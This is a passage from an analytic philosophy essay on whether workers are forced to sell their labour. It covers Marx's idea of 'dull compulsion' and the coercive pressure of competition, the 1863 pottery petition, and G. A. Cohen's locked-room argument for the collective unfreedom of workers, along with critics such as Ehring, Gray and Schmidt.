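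The compulsion also affects people who have no employer. A worker whose parents or neighbours had land to spare could live with them and refuse the job, so Mau argues that the compulsion requires nearly everyone outside the owning class to lack such means. Somebody also has to raise children and cook meals without a wage, and where women do this work, they depend on employers indirectly, through a husband's pay.

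Mau thinks economic power relies on the state, which guarantees property by law and, if necessary, by violence. A hungry man outside a full granary differs from a hungry man in a desert because he would eat if the guards let him. So part of what looks like natural necessity in his case depends on threats of punishment, which Hayek himself counts as coercion, though usually a mild form.

Cohen instead took Marx's phrase "dull compulsion" to mean an illusion that workers acquire, the belief that their position is natural. In Mau's terms, that would make it a form of ideology. Marx's text gives this reading some support. Just before the phrase, he writes that "education, tradition, habit" lead workers to regard the conditions of capitalist production as self-evident laws of nature. Just after it, he puts "natural laws of production" in quotation marks.

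But Marx immediately explains that by those laws he means the worker's dependence on capital, which he says the conditions of production guarantee. Dull compulsion also doesn't seem to be an illusion, because a worker who read *Capital* and was convinced by it would still need her wages. Mau's reading is therefore better. Little in Cohen's own theory depends on this, since he argued on other grounds that workers are forced to sell their labour because they lack acceptable alternatives.

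### One maker doubles his output

Mau thinks that owners are subject to economic power too, a view reflected in the title of his 2023 Jacobin interview, *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike*. He calls the relation between owners and workers vertical, and the relation among competing producers horizontal. Marx's best account of how the horizontal pressure works is a calculation in chapter 12 of *Capital*.

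Marx imagines a trade in which a worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up sixpence worth of materials and equipment, and an hour's labour adds another sixpence, so each sells for a shilling, or 12 pence. The day's output brings in 12 shillings. Six of these replace the materials and equipment, five pay the worker's wage, and one is left for the owner.

Then one owner finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. The day's labour still adds six shillings, but it is now spread over twice as many articles, so each one costs ninepence on Marx's reckoning instead of a shilling. At the old price the owner would gain an extra threepence on each, but to find buyers for twice as many articles he drops his price to, say, tenpence, which is still a penny above ninepence. He takes 20 shillings a day, and after paying 12 for materials and five for the wage he has three left,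 where he used to have one.

Marx says that competition now forces the other makers to adopt the new method, but he doesn't work out what happens to a maker who refuses. On his figures, each worker's 12 articles a day would sell at tenpence each, bringing in ten shillings. Materials and the wage cost 11 shillings, so the owner would lose a shilling a day on every worker.

| Per worker per day | Old method, price 12d | First maker with new method, price 10d | Rival with old method, price 10d | All makers with new method, price 9d |
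|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles made | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Sales | 12s | 20s | 10s | 18s |
| Materials and equipment | 6s | 12s | 6s | 12s |
| Wage | 5s | 5s | 5s | 5s |
| Left for the owner | 1s | 3s | loss of 1s | 1s |

The last column shows why the first maker's advantage is temporary. He earned more because his articles took less labour than the trade's average. Once everyone uses the new method, that average falls and brings the price down to ninepence. Each owner again earns a shilling a day, but must now make twice as many articles to earn it. Anyone still using the old method would lose two shillings a day on every worker.

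Marlow Kettles went through the same sequence, since copying Brightwell's method only brought its profit back to where it had started.

Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition". In a footnote he quotes an earlier statement of the idea from a 1720 pamphlet on trade with India: if a neighbour can sell cheaply by using less labour, "I must contrive to sell as cheap as he". The argument requires only that one maker's cost per article falls and that customers prefer to pay less. It does not depend on Marx's theory that labour time determines value, which most economists now reject.

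The example is less convincing about the first maker. Marx says that he too is under compulsion, because he has to cut his price to sell the larger output. But by Marx's own figures, he could have used half the labour to make the same 12 articles, kept the price at a shilling, and cleared three shillings and sixpence, which is sixpence more than he gets by selling 24 at tenpence. Expanding would be more profitable if he could sell all 24 at elevenpence, so the exact sums should not be given much weight. Still, the rivals are compelled only after someone chooses to expand, and that person acts from the hope of gain.

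Owners may not feel the pressure of competition as necessity. Marx writes that it enters the individual capitalist's mind as his own motives. An owner who installs a new machine may think of himself as ambitious, and he may be right. The compulsion would become apparent only if he tried to do without the machine.

### Good or ill will

Marx applies the same idea to the treatment of workers. Much of the chapter on the working day catalogues overwork in English industry, drawing largely on official reports. Marx accuses capital of ignoring workers' health and length of life unless society compels it to consider them. He adds that this does not depend on the "good or ill will" of the individual capitalist, because free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on all capitalists from outside.

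Marx made a similar point earlier in the chapter, where an imagined worker grants that his employer may be a model citizen and perhaps a member of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The worker demands a normal working day as a seller who wants the full value of his goods, without appealing to the employer's heart.

The figures from the article trade illustrate Marx's point. Suppose a kind owner cuts the working day from 12 hours to ten and keeps the wage the same, while his competitors change nothing. His worker now makes ten articles, which sell for ten shillings. Materials cost five shillings and the wage is five, so the owner makes no profit. He could continue only until his savings ran out, and then a less kind owner would probably take over his customers and workers.

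Despite the law, a conscientious owner still faced this pressure if his rivals cheated. The factory inspectors calculated that a mill owner who started a quarter of an hour early, finished late and cut into mealtimes could gain five hours and 40 minutes a week, or 27 extra working days a year.

Some of the evidence, though, points to greed more than fear. The inspectors described illegal overwork as a temptation that many owners could not resist, and one employer said that ten extra minutes of work a day would earn him a thousand pounds a year. An employer who says that is not on the edge of bankruptcy. When profits are comfortable, an owner's character can make a real difference to how his workers live, at least for a time. Marx's claim is more plausible about a whole trade over many years than about a particular owner in the short term. This leaves open whether competition ever strictly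 forces owners, and how far it excuses them.

### Twenty-six pottery firms ask for a law

Marx supports the sentence about good and ill will with a footnote. He reports that 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned early in 1863 for "some legislative enactment". He explains that competition with other capitalists kept them from voluntarily limiting children's working time.

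H. A. Bruce, the minister who brought in the eventual bill, told the Commons that the potteries employed 4,500 children aged 8 to 12 and 6,500 young people aged 13 to 18, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. Children generally worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best masters and sometimes 13 or 14 under the worst. Some turned a potter's wheel all day, while others carried newly moulded plates into a drying room that was often 120 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit. A local doctor had told an official inquiry that each generation of potters was more stunted than the last.

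The magazine Once a Week confirmed the number of firms in September 1863. Twenty-six of the principal potteries had written to the Home Secretary, rather than to Parliament, to request an inquiry as a first step towards bringing their industry under the Factory Act. They were a minority of the district's factories, which numbered about 180.

The owners' reasons are less certain than Marx suggests. He quotes them as saying that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent the evils, much as they deplored them. Bruce gave the Commons a fuller version, in which the owners explained that only some employers would agree to such a scheme. The word "competition" comes from Marx's introduction to the quotation and appears in neither the quotation itself nor Bruce's summary.

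It may still be the right explanation. If 26 firms had sent their child workers home early and 150 had not, the 26 might well have lost business. But the owners could also have simply meant that an agreement among some firms would not help the children in the others.

Another reason, according to *Once a Week*, was that the owners could not control their workmen. According to Bruce, the adult potters, not the owners, employed the boys. A potter might stay away on Monday and Tuesday and then keep his boys at work late for the rest of the week, sometimes all through Friday night. The magazine reported that the men threatened to leave at once if an owner brought in steam power to turn the wheels, saying it would take bread from their children's mouths. Manufacturers told the official commissioners that they couldn't correct the men's habits without risking a disturbance and late orders.

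This doesn't fit neatly into Marx's picture, in which the owner lengthens the day and the worker resists. Competition could still have played a part. A firm that disciplined its potters on its own might have lost them to a laxer firm nearby, in which case the owners were competing for skilled men as well as for customers. The surviving phrases of the petition don't prove this, but the episode shows that some owners wanted a restriction they believed they could not achieve by agreement.

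Marx's second example, in the same footnote, is better evidence of competitive pressure. Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The richer firms, which did both spinning and weaving, used the reduced output to expand, which hurt the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day, which would also bind their rivals, and promised money for the campaign.

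The pottery owners got a law fairly quickly. According to Hansard, Bruce told the Commons in July 1863 that the government had no plan to legislate, but that ministers would consider the matter over the recess. He presented a bill the following March, and The Spectator reported that it passed its second reading in June without a division. The Factory Acts Extension Act of 1864 applied the existing factory laws to six new industries, including pottery, according to The Peel Web, a history site. Under those laws, no child under eight could work, and children under 13 could work at most six and a half hours a day. To ease the change, the bill at first let potteries treat children of 11, and later 12, as if they were 13.

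The owners had wanted a slightly different law. Viscount Ingestre told the Commons that their petition had asked for a ban on employing children under ten. He and other members who spoke for the district preferred this to the half-time system, under which younger children split the day between work and school. Masters had complained that half-time would leave them short of children, since they would need two to do the work of one. Competition may explain why the owners wanted a rule for everyone, but it doesn't explain why they preferred a ban, and convenience probably had something to do with that.

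Charles Adderley, whose constituents included the pottery manufacturers, came close to Marx's argument in the same debate when he described the Factory Act as "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". Adderley supported the principle of the bill and did not oppose capitalism. One can accept Marx's account of why good will is not enough and conclude only that an industry needs a minimum standard.

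The factory laws also give a reason to doubt how strongly competition compelled owners. In another footnote, Marx calls the English cotton industry the model industry of England since Parliament put it under the Act of 1850, and says its workers were better off in every respect than those on the Continent. He also quotes an inspector's report that Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. If competition required the longest possible day, Prussian mills should have driven the English ones out of business. They did not, presumably because the English had other advantages, such as better machines. Employers who predict ruin may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Sir Francis Crossley, an MP who said he had looked on the first Factory Act "with great fear", told the Commons in 1864 that its effects had been good in every direction.

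### Cheaper goods and higher wages

One objection is that competition also benefits people. The makers who had to adopt the new method suffered some inconvenience, but their customers, most of whom are workers, now pay ninepence for what used to cost a shilling. Firms that compete for workers also have to offer better pay.

Economists who stress these benefits usually treat competition as the opposite of power. Palermo (2017), in *Competition*, a Marxist study of the idea, observes that they define competition as the absence of market power, and so attribute economic coercion to too little competition. Palermo thinks the reverse is true, and calls free competition the strongest form of class power. Marx's examples don't support a claim that strong. In the town with one employer, which worried even Hayek, a second employer would clearly make workers less dependent.

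Marx accepts much of the objection. Cheaper goods fit his theory, since chapter 12 sets out to explain why owners keep making things cheaper. He thinks owners as a class benefit when the goods that workers live on fall in price. In his example, a day's labour adds six shillings of value, and the necessities that a worker buys with a day's wage fall from five shillings to three. If the wage also falls to three, the worker lives as before, while the owner's share rises from one shilling to three.

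The argument depends on the wage falling as far as prices do, which Marx largely assumes. Suppose the wage falls only to four shillings. The worker can then buy a third more than before, and the owner's share still doubles, from one shilling to two. Industrial countries have since come much closer to this case, with large gains in what an hour's pay will buy. Marx's theory can partly allow for such gains, since he says in the chapter on the working day that workers' needs vary with the general level of social advancement. But he gives no reason in chapter 12 to expect that workers will gain nothing.

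Marx also accepts that wages can rise. In chapter 25, he argues that when owners invest more, they need more workers, which pushes pay up. He compares the result to a longer and looser "golden chain". But in Mau's summary of the argument, higher wages eventually slow investment, which reduces the demand for labour and brings wages back down. The unemployed also make it easier for employers to discipline those who still have jobs. Mau finds this a convincing account of why capitalism always produces some unemployment. He does not accept Marx's further claim that the number of surplus workers must grow in the long run, which he says rests on questionable assumptions.

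Cheaper production need not give workers more free time. Marx gives the example of a worker who makes 120 articles in a 12-hour day and then learns to work ten times as fast. He could now make 120 in 72 minutes, but the owner has no reason to send him home then. The owner may keep him for 12 hours and get 1,200 articles, or lengthen the day to 14 hours and get 1,400. English factory hours did fall in Marx's lifetime, but he credited this to Parliament and the workers' movement.

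The benefits of competition do not refute the claim that it compels people, and Hayek would agree. For example, a worker who earns twice what her grandmother did, but spends it all, will still be in financial trouble a month after losing her job.

But higher pay can weaken the compulsion, which Marx's sharp division between people who own the means of production and people who don't tends to hide. A worker with a year's living expenses saved can refuse a bad job for months, and one with ten years' expenses could perhaps open a shop. Neither owns a factory, yet both are in a very different position from a labourer who has to find work by Friday. Marx does not say how much a worker would need before she stopped being "compelled to sell it voluntarily".

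## G. A. Cohen: being forced, and being unfree together

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), Cohen offered a test for when someone has no choice but to take a job. He asked whether the proletariat, Marx's name for the class of wage workers, is forced to sell its labour-power. He argued that most individual workers in Britain are not forced to work for an employer, but that British workers as a class are not free to stop doing so.

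### No acceptable alternative

Some defenders of capitalism say that workers are not forced to take jobs, because they can live on state benefits, beg, or trust to luck. Cohen agrees that workers are free to do all of these things, and even to starve, since nobody would stop them. But he thinks they can still be forced to work. When people say "I was forced to, I had no choice", they usually mean that no alternative was worth considering, not that none existed. So Cohen defines being forced as having no reasonable or acceptable alternative. Unlike Robert Nozick, he does not require that someone wrongfully limited the alternatives.

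Late in the essay, in answer to an objection about risk, Cohen explains what makes an alternative unacceptable. If someone does A and could do B instead, B is unacceptable if and only if it is both worse than A and particularly bad.

Suppose Ana has two job offers that are alike except that one pays $4,000 a month and the other $3,900. The second job is worse, but nobody would say she is forced to take the first. If an alternative were unacceptable just because it was worse, anyone who did what was clearly best for them would be forced to do it, and Cohen rejects that result.

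Suppose a condemned man may choose between hanging and a firing squad, and dreads both equally. If being particularly bad were enough to make an alternative unacceptable, he would be forced to choose hanging, because the firing squad is particularly bad. By the same reasoning, he would be forced to choose the firing squad. He is forced to accept one or the other, but he isn't forced to choose hanging.

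The test depends on how bad the alternatives are, so a person can be forced to do something pleasant. A woman who loves her job and would be destitute without it is forced to keep it, even if she never thinks of leaving.

### More exits than people leaving

Cohen thinks a worker's most promising alternative to a job is a small business. He points to immigrants who came to Britain with no money or useful connections and worked for wages. They saved part of the price of a shop, borrowed the rest, and kept their shops open far longer than the previous owners had. He claims that most British workers could raise money in the same way. If so, most of them have an acceptable alternative to working for an employer.

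One might object that these immigrants were forced to work for wages while they were saving, and that their success shows only that they were not forced to remain workers. Cohen replies by distinguishing when someone is forced from when the action takes place. A worker may be forced on Tuesday to work on Tuesday without being forced on Tuesday to work on Wednesday, if she can do something on Tuesday that would free her from working the next day. When Marxists say that workers are forced to sell their labour-power, they mean forced to go on selling it for a considerable time. A labourer who has to find work by Friday is forced to work this week, but she may not be forced to work for wages for the next ten years.

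A more serious objection is that capitalism needs a large workforce, so only a few workers can ever become shopkeepers. Cohen accepts this but denies that it forces any particular person to remain a worker.

Suppose the town where Marlow Kettles dismissed 20 people has one empty shop, and the bank would lend any of them the money to open it. None of them wants it. If Tom Reyes, one of the 20, changed his mind, nobody would compete with him, so he is free to take the shop. The same is true of each of the other 19. Only one of them could have it, but as long as nobody is trying to get it, each of them has an alternative.

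Cohen thought that Britain as a whole was like this. There were few ways out of the working class, but more than there were workers trying to use them, so he concluded that at most a minority of workers were forced to sell their labour-power.

Oddly, this means that whether Tom is forced to work for wages depends partly on what his former colleagues want. If one of them takes the shop, Tom loses his alternative, even though his own skills, savings and wishes have not changed. Cohen accepts this and bases the other half of his argument on it.

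### Ten people and one key

Cohen imagines ten people in a room with one heavy locked door and one heavy key. Any of them could pick up the key and open the door with some effort. But a jailer has installed a device that lets only one person through, after which the door closes for good. Nobody tries to leave. Perhaps the room is comfortable, or they are lazy, or each wrongly believes that the others would snatch the key.

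Each of the ten is individually free to leave, because the other nine are not going to try for the key and would not get in that person's way. But at least nine of them are certain to stay.

Cohen says that the ten nevertheless suffer from collective unfreedom. A group is collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it. The smaller the proportion who could do it, the greater the collective unfreedom. With one key, one person in ten could leave, a ratio of 0.1. In Cohen's version with two doors and two keys, the ratio is 0.2, so the group is less unfree.

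| Keys, each good for one exit | People individually free to leave, if nobody else tries | Most who could leave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ten | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The table shows why counting individual freedoms is misleading. The first key raises the number of people free to leave from zero to ten, and the other nine keys add nothing. Yet a prisoner would much rather be in a room with ten keys than in a room with one.

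If the jailer had chained nine people to the wall and left the tenth within reach of the key, the ratio would still be 0.1, but each of the nine would be individually unfree. Cohen is mainly interested in groups in which more people are individually free than could act on that freedom together.

In such a group, each prisoner is free to leave only on the condition that the others do not use the same freedom. Suppose Ben has a fever and plans to leave on Friday, when he will be strong enough to lift the key. On Thursday Carla walks out. She has no quarrel with Ben and may not know about his plan, but he can now never leave. Before Thursday, he was free to go in the ordinary sense that nobody would have stopped him, but he could not count on that freedom lasting even a day.

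Cohen then suggests that the ten might instead stay because they care about one another and none wants to escape alone. If they demanded their freedom, the jailer could hardly reply that they are already free, even though each of them individually is. Their loyalty makes their collective unfreedom obvious, but it would be absurd to say that loyalty created it. Cohen infers that they were also collectively unfree when they stayed merely out of laziness.

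Cohen similarly concludes that the proletariat is "collectively unfree, an imprisoned class", even if each worker is free to leave it. This answers people who tell a worker that her position is her own fault because she could have opened a shop. She may have to accept that she could have, but not all workers could get out that way, and she can still object to the position of workers generally.

### A hotel coach and a job on the buses

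Collective unfreedom is often harmless. In another of Cohen's examples, a hotel with 100 guests offers an outing in a coach with 40 seats, and only 30 guests want to go. By his definition the guests are collectively unfree to go, with a ratio of 0.4 (40 seats for 100 guests), which sounds absurd when ten seats will be empty.

Cohen still calls the guests collectively unfree. If all 100 wanted to go, we would readily say that they were not all free to, and not wanting to do something does not make a person free to do it. A prisoner who has no wish to see Paris is still unfree to go there, though he has less to regret. Cohen adds that the hotel presumably ordered one coach because it expected one to be enough, and would have ordered more if more guests had been interested. In that case, the guests' unfreedom is a technicality, but it would be more than that if the town had only one coach. Workers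 are closer to this second situation, because a town that can support 30 corner shops cannot support 300, however many people want to own one.

Each worker in a city may be free to become a bus conductor, but there are only a few hundred such jobs, so the ratio of openings to people is far lower than in the locked room. Nobody has a serious complaint about this, because people who can't be conductors can do other work that is about as good.

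The ratio therefore measures how much collective unfreedom there is but not how much it matters, which Cohen thinks also depends on how important the action is. In his view, workers' collective unfreedom is bad because those who remain workers must work under the control of others. So the locked room example cannot by itself show that anything is wrong with capitalism. Someone who thinks that working for a good employer is as pleasant as running a shop could accept everything Cohen says about the key and see no reason to worry.

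### Can everyone reach the key?

The philosopher George Brenkert challenged Cohen's inference from the number of exits to the freedom of each worker. Cohen restated and defended it in a reply, *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985). The inference holds in the imaginary room because Cohen stipulates that each of the ten could pick up the key. In a real economy it needs a further premise, that an unused exit is open to whichever worker we choose. If the bank lends only to homeowners, the empty shop may stay empty for years without Tom Reyes, who rents, ever being free to take it. If there are more exits than applicants, we know that someone could leave, but we would need to know who qualifies for the loans to conclude that nearly everyone could.

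Another objection is that many workers could not run a business, because they lack commercial sense or do not know how to present themselves well. Cohen answers that these workers are free to leave their class but unable to, just as a poor swimmer at Dover is free to swim the English Channel but unable to do it. Spinelli (2013) points out in *¿Es relevantemente libre el trabajador en el capitalismo (contemporáneo)?* that Cohen makes an exception if other people's actions, even unintentional ones, caused the incapacity. Poor schooling might be an example.

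This reply is hard to reconcile with Cohen's own account of being forced. Suppose a man who cannot swim is on a sinking boat 200 yards from shore, and the owner of the only lifeboat wants $10,000 for a place in it. He is free, in Cohen's sense, to swim ashore, because nobody would stop him. But he is surely forced to pay, because swimming is not an alternative worth considering if he can't swim. If that is right, a worker who would certainly fail as a shopkeeper may be forced to work for wages even though no one is stopping her from opening a shop. Cohen's argument then covers only workers with a fair chance of succeeding as shopkeepers.

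### The risk of trying to leave

Chaim Tannenbaum raised the objection that led Cohen to spell out his test. New businesses often fail, and people who try and fail are often worse off than if they had never tried. Tannenbaum therefore thought that opening a business was too poor a prospect for most workers to count as an acceptable alternative.

Suppose Tom Reyes can get a warehouse job that pays $2,400 a month. If he opens a repair shop instead, he has a 40% chance of making $3,500 a month and a 60% chance of failing and ending up in the warehouse with debts that leave him $1,600 a month. On average, the shop would bring him 0.4 × 3,500 + 0.6 × 1,600 = $2,360 a month, which is $40 less than the warehouse.

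Cohen took Tannenbaum's objection to rest on the principle that an alternative is acceptable only if its expected utility is at least as high as that of what the person does. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their likelihood. If dollars roughly measure utility, this principle implies that Tom is forced to work in the warehouse because of a difference of $40 a month. This is the same mistake as saying Ana is forced to take the slightly better job. Cohen therefore replaced the principle with his test, under which the shop is unacceptable only if trying it would be both worse than working in the warehouse and particularly bad.

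The test corrects the principle but does not settle Tom's case. Cohen concedes that Tannenbaum's objection survives in substance if trying to open a small business is a particularly bad thing to do, and he finds it hard to say whether it is. He is also unsure whether to judge this by the worker's own preferences or by a more objective standard. A cautious man with three children may dread opening a shop, while a gambler with the same savings may see it as an adventure. If only their preferences count, the cautious man could be forced into the warehouse and the gambler not, although both have the same job offers and chances. Spinelli reasonably judges Cohen's reply inconclusive.

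Spinelli blames the use of expected utility as the only measure of whether an alternative is acceptable. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that freedom depends on how things come about as well as on what people end up with. Someone who would have spent the afternoon at home anyway loses freedom if another person makes her stay there, even though she spends it the same way.

Averages can also hide the danger of an alternative. Ehring (1989), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, considers a case that an anonymous referee suggested. On a scale where anything below 4 is a disaster, an alternative offers an 80% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of 1. Its expected utility is 4.2, just above the disaster level, but the referee thought the one-in-five chance of disaster made it too risky to count as acceptable, even though success is likely. For Tom, the question would then be how bad it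 is to live on $1,600 a month, and the figure of $2,360 would be of little use.

Ehring's other main example is a prison with a release scheme. A prisoner who works hard and saves may leave for six months. He has a 5% chance of both doing well outside and then winning a lottery, in which case he never has to return. That outcome has a utility of 50. Otherwise he goes back, which has a utility of 5, and must work and save for a year before he can try again. Staying in prison has a utility of 10. The scheme's expected utility is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 5 = 7.25, which is worse than staying but, Ehring supposes, not particularly bad.

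By Cohen's test, these prisoners are not forced to stay in prison. But a prisoner would need 20 attempts on average to get out permanently, which would take about 30 years. Ehring says the prisoners are free to leave for a time but, in an important sense, forced to remain prisoners. He thinks workers are in a similar position if they can open a shop but will probably lose it.

This objection is effective because it relies on Cohen's own point about time. Cohen had argued that having to work on Tuesday doesn't make someone forced in the Marxist sense, which concerns a longer period. If so, a year without an employer doesn't make someone free in that sense either. To know how many exits there are, we would have to count only the businesses that last.

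Ehring concludes that individual workers are less free than Cohen suggests, but that there is no definite answer to whether they are forced to sell their labour-power, because freedom in such cases is a matter of degree and we can't draw a line at which workers become forced. That seems right about cases like Tom's but is less convincing about the extremes. A worker with no savings, no credit and a week's food is forced to take a job, and one who has just inherited two profitable shops is not.

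Reiman (1992), in *An Alternative to 'Distributive' Marxism*, notes that he had already answered Cohen's point about small businesses in an earlier article. As Spinelli reports the argument, a small owner who has borrowed to start up must pass part of what she earns to her lenders, so in effect she still sells some of her labour to people with capital. This seems to stretch the idea of selling labour too far, since it would also apply to a dentist with a mortgage. A lender can demand monthly repayments but doesn't usually control the owner's working day. Cohen had pointed out that small owners gain the independence of being their own boss, and he thought that left-wingers were in no position to look down on it.

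### Do telephone users suffer too?

In *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (Gray, 1988), the political philosopher John Gray, who thought that capitalist institutions best promote freedom, objected that Cohen's argument applies to every economic system, since each contains positions that not everybody can hold at once. If that is enough to make people unfree, workers are unfree under every system, and Cohen has found no special fault in capitalism. Gray gives the example of a telephone system whose subscribers can't all use it at the same time. We do not usually think that this makes them unfree as a class.

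Cohen had partly admitted the premise. In a footnote he quoted with approval a remark by Jon Elster, another philosopher who reworked Marx with analytic methods, that such structures "pervade social life". He could accept that telephone users are collectively unfree but say that this hardly matters, as with the hotel guests. A caller who finds the lines busy can try again in ten minutes, unlike a prisoner, who can never get out once the door is shut.

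That answer is good for telephones but less helpful for comparing whole economies. If the state owned every business and nobody could open a shop, no worker could leave wage labour for a business of their own, so the ratio would be zero. In Britain in 1983 it was above zero. On this measure alone, workers were less unfree under British capitalism than they would have been under that kind of socialism.

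A socialist could reply that leaving wage labour would matter less if workers ran their workplaces together, because they would no longer be under anyone else's control. That may be true, but it depends on what the work would be like and who would really be in charge, and the locked room example doesn't address either question. Gray's objection does not refute the claim that workers are collectively unfree, but it does show that we cannot use that claim to choose between capitalism and socialism until we have compared what each system does to the people who can't leave.

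### The prisoners' power over one another

Cohen's room also raises a puzzle about how to measure the freedom of a society. Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares it with a second room, in which each prisoner can leave without shutting the others in. Nobody leaves either room. If we add up individual freedoms, the two rooms are about equal, because all ten prisoners are free to leave in each. Yet the second room plainly has more freedom. Either a society's freedom is more than the sum of its members' freedom, or we have missed something about the freedom of the individuals in Cohen's room.

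Schmidt prefers to say that we have missed something, partly because freedom is valuable for individuals and partly because everyone belongs to many groups. If groups can be unfree in their own right, we need to know which ones count, since a worker belongs to a class and perhaps a church, but also to the set of people who share her surname.

The worry is made worse because Cohen's ratio depends on which group of workers we count. With one empty shop, the ratio is one in 20 for the workers whom Marlow dismissed. If the town has 2,000 workers, the ratio for all of them is one in 2,000. Tom belongs to both groups, and we can't tell from the definition which ratio describes his situation. Cohen would presumably choose the working class as a whole because he was interested in class, but that reason comes from his theory of society, not from his definition.

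Schmidt's own solution uses the republican theory of freedom, on which people are unfree if they are dominated, meaning that someone else has unchecked power over them, whether or not that person uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Nobody interferes with the slave, but she can do as she likes only because her master allows it. In Cohen's room, each prisoner could lock in all the others for good by walking out, so each has less freedom than a prisoner in the second room. We can therefore explain the difference without adding a separate kind of freedom that belongs to groups.

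A prisoner could protect himself by leaving first, but Schmidt objects that this would mean locking up nine people forever. He compares the prisoner to Maria, whom Joe keeps humiliating in public and who could stop him only by shooting him. Nobody would say that Maria controls Joe, or that she consents to his insults because she hasn't shot him.

The same theory deals with Gray's telephone example. Only a large number of subscribers acting together could stop someone else from making a call, and they rarely coordinate. The telephone also gives everyone many options that nobody has the power to take away.

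Schmidt compares his solution with one based on the work of Matthew Kramer, who thinks we should consider the quality of people's freedoms as well as their number. On that view, a prisoner's freedom to leave Cohen's room is less valuable because he can use it only by trapping the others. Schmidt objects that this accounts for how a prisoner's leaving affects the others, but not for how he depends on them. Suppose you are innocent and your nine cellmates are guilty. If you leave, they will serve the sentences they deserve, but if one of them leaves, you will stay for life. You must wait two hours before you may go. Your leaving would wrong no one, so Kramer's point doesn't apply, but during those two hours, whether you ever get out depends on the other nine.

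This is a convincing account of ten people with one key, but it fits larger groups less well. Suppose 1,000 people are in a prison with 500 keys, each good for one exit. No individual can shut anyone else in by leaving, because hundreds of keys will remain. If we apply what Schmidt says about telephones, the prisoners have hardly any power over one another. But at least 500 of them will remain in prison, and they would be better off with 1,000 keys. Domination among the prisoners can't explain why, but Cohen's ratio can, because it rises from 0.5 to 1.

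The working class is much more like the large prison than the small one. Schmidt points out that Kramer's account of the room does not apply to workers, because a worker who leaves the class does not usually take away everyone else's freedom. He recognises that his own account does not apply either, because capitalists seem to dominate workers more than workers dominate one another. He gives other reasons for thinking that workers are less free than owners. One, from the philosopher Ian Carter, is that a worker must give up more to move up. She may be free to start a business or to spend her evenings with her children, but not to do both. Another is that workers are less likely to succeed in becoming owners than owners are to remain owners.

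Schmidt's other reasons concern power. Employers have largely unchecked power over their workers, and a worker who tries to move up depends on other people with power over her, such as admissions officers, scholarship funds and the managers who hire graduates. If they can reject her because of her background or on a gut feeling, her freedom to move up depends on their goodwill, even if they accept her.

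All of this may be true, but Cohen's complaint is different. Suppose a government forced universities, banks and employers to judge every applicant strictly on merit, and gave workers the power to challenge their managers' orders. That would remove most of the domination Schmidt describes. But if the economy still had room for only one new shopkeeper for every 50 workers, the other 49 would remain employees, even if the banks had chosen the one fairly.

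## Does compulsion need someone who compels?

Suppose that Tom Reyes, one of the 20 workers whom Marlow Kettles dismissed, has spent his savings and takes a warehouse job because he has nothing else to live on. Hayek would say that circumstances compelled him to take it, Marx that economic relations compelled him, and Cohen that he was forced. All three could be right, because Hayek denies only that somebody coerced Tom, and Cohen's test for being forced does not require that anybody did the forcing.

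In *Capital*, Marx used the same German word, *Zwang*, for what English translations call the "dull compulsion" (*stummer Zwang*) that keeps workers working and the "coercive laws" (*Zwangsgesetze*) that drive owners to compete. Because the translations use two words, English readers might wrongly conclude that Marx thought competition coerced owners while need merely compelled workers. A German speaker can use *Zwang* for a robber's threat, for hunger or for an obsessive habit. Using the word therefore does not commit Marx to the view that competition coerces anyone in Hayek's sense, and he could have given up the English word "coercion" without changing his argument.

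They would still disagree about whether Tom is less free. Hayek holds that pressure nobody aimed at Tom affects his freedom no more than a fire or a flood would. Some critics reply that a flood can take away freedom too. Others say that people create the market's pressure, unlike a flood's. They disagree about whether Tom is less free only if those people did something wrong, or whether it is enough that they have power over him.

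### The landslide and the cave

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973) that the source of pressure makes no difference to how freely someone acts. He accepted that only another person can coerce us, but thought this was just a convenient way to use the word. We resent an obstacle more when a person put it there, which Frankfurt attributed to pride and a sense of injustice, not to a love of liberty.

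A hiker wants to take the short path home. On Monday, rocks are falling on it, and on Tuesday, a man above it threatens to roll rocks onto anyone who passes. She takes the long path both days, for the same reason and with the same inconvenience. If she was free to choose on Monday, it is hard to see what freedom she lost on Tuesday.

But Frankfurt sets a demanding standard for coercion. He thought a threat coerces people only if their desire to avoid the harm is so strong that they can't help giving in. Someone who weighs a threat and sensibly complies has not been coerced in this sense, even by a gunman. Tom compared several job advertisements before he chose the warehouse, so he probably wasn't coerced by this standard either. Hayek's critics can take from Frankfurt the principle that the source of compulsion doesn't matter, but they need a weaker standard, such as Cohen's, to conclude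 that the labour market leaves many people with no real choice.

We can change Cohen's locked room so that nobody built the trap. Suppose ten people are in a cave where a rockfall has narrowed the exit, and the next person through will bring down the rest of the roof. They are as badly placed as Cohen's prisoners, although there is no jailer. Once one leaves, the others are forced to stay, because they have no alternative at all.

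But the rockfall may not have made them *unfree*. By the distinction Cohen applied to the poor swimmer at Dover, the ten are unable to leave together, but nobody has made them unfree to do so. Nature can therefore force people without reducing their freedom in this sense. So even if need forces Tom to take a job, a critic of Hayek who accepts Cohen's distinction must still show that human action contributed to Tom's situation before calling him unfree.

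Hayek discusses a similar case near the start of *The Constitution of Liberty*, where he says that a climber trapped in a crevasse is unfree only figuratively. He could add that the hiker's Monday and Tuesday differ because the man on the hill can move to the long path tomorrow if he learns that she uses it, and falling rocks can't. This is a good reason to fear the man more, but it explains less about Tuesday itself, when he took away one path and left her the other, just as the rocks had done.

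### The law behind the price

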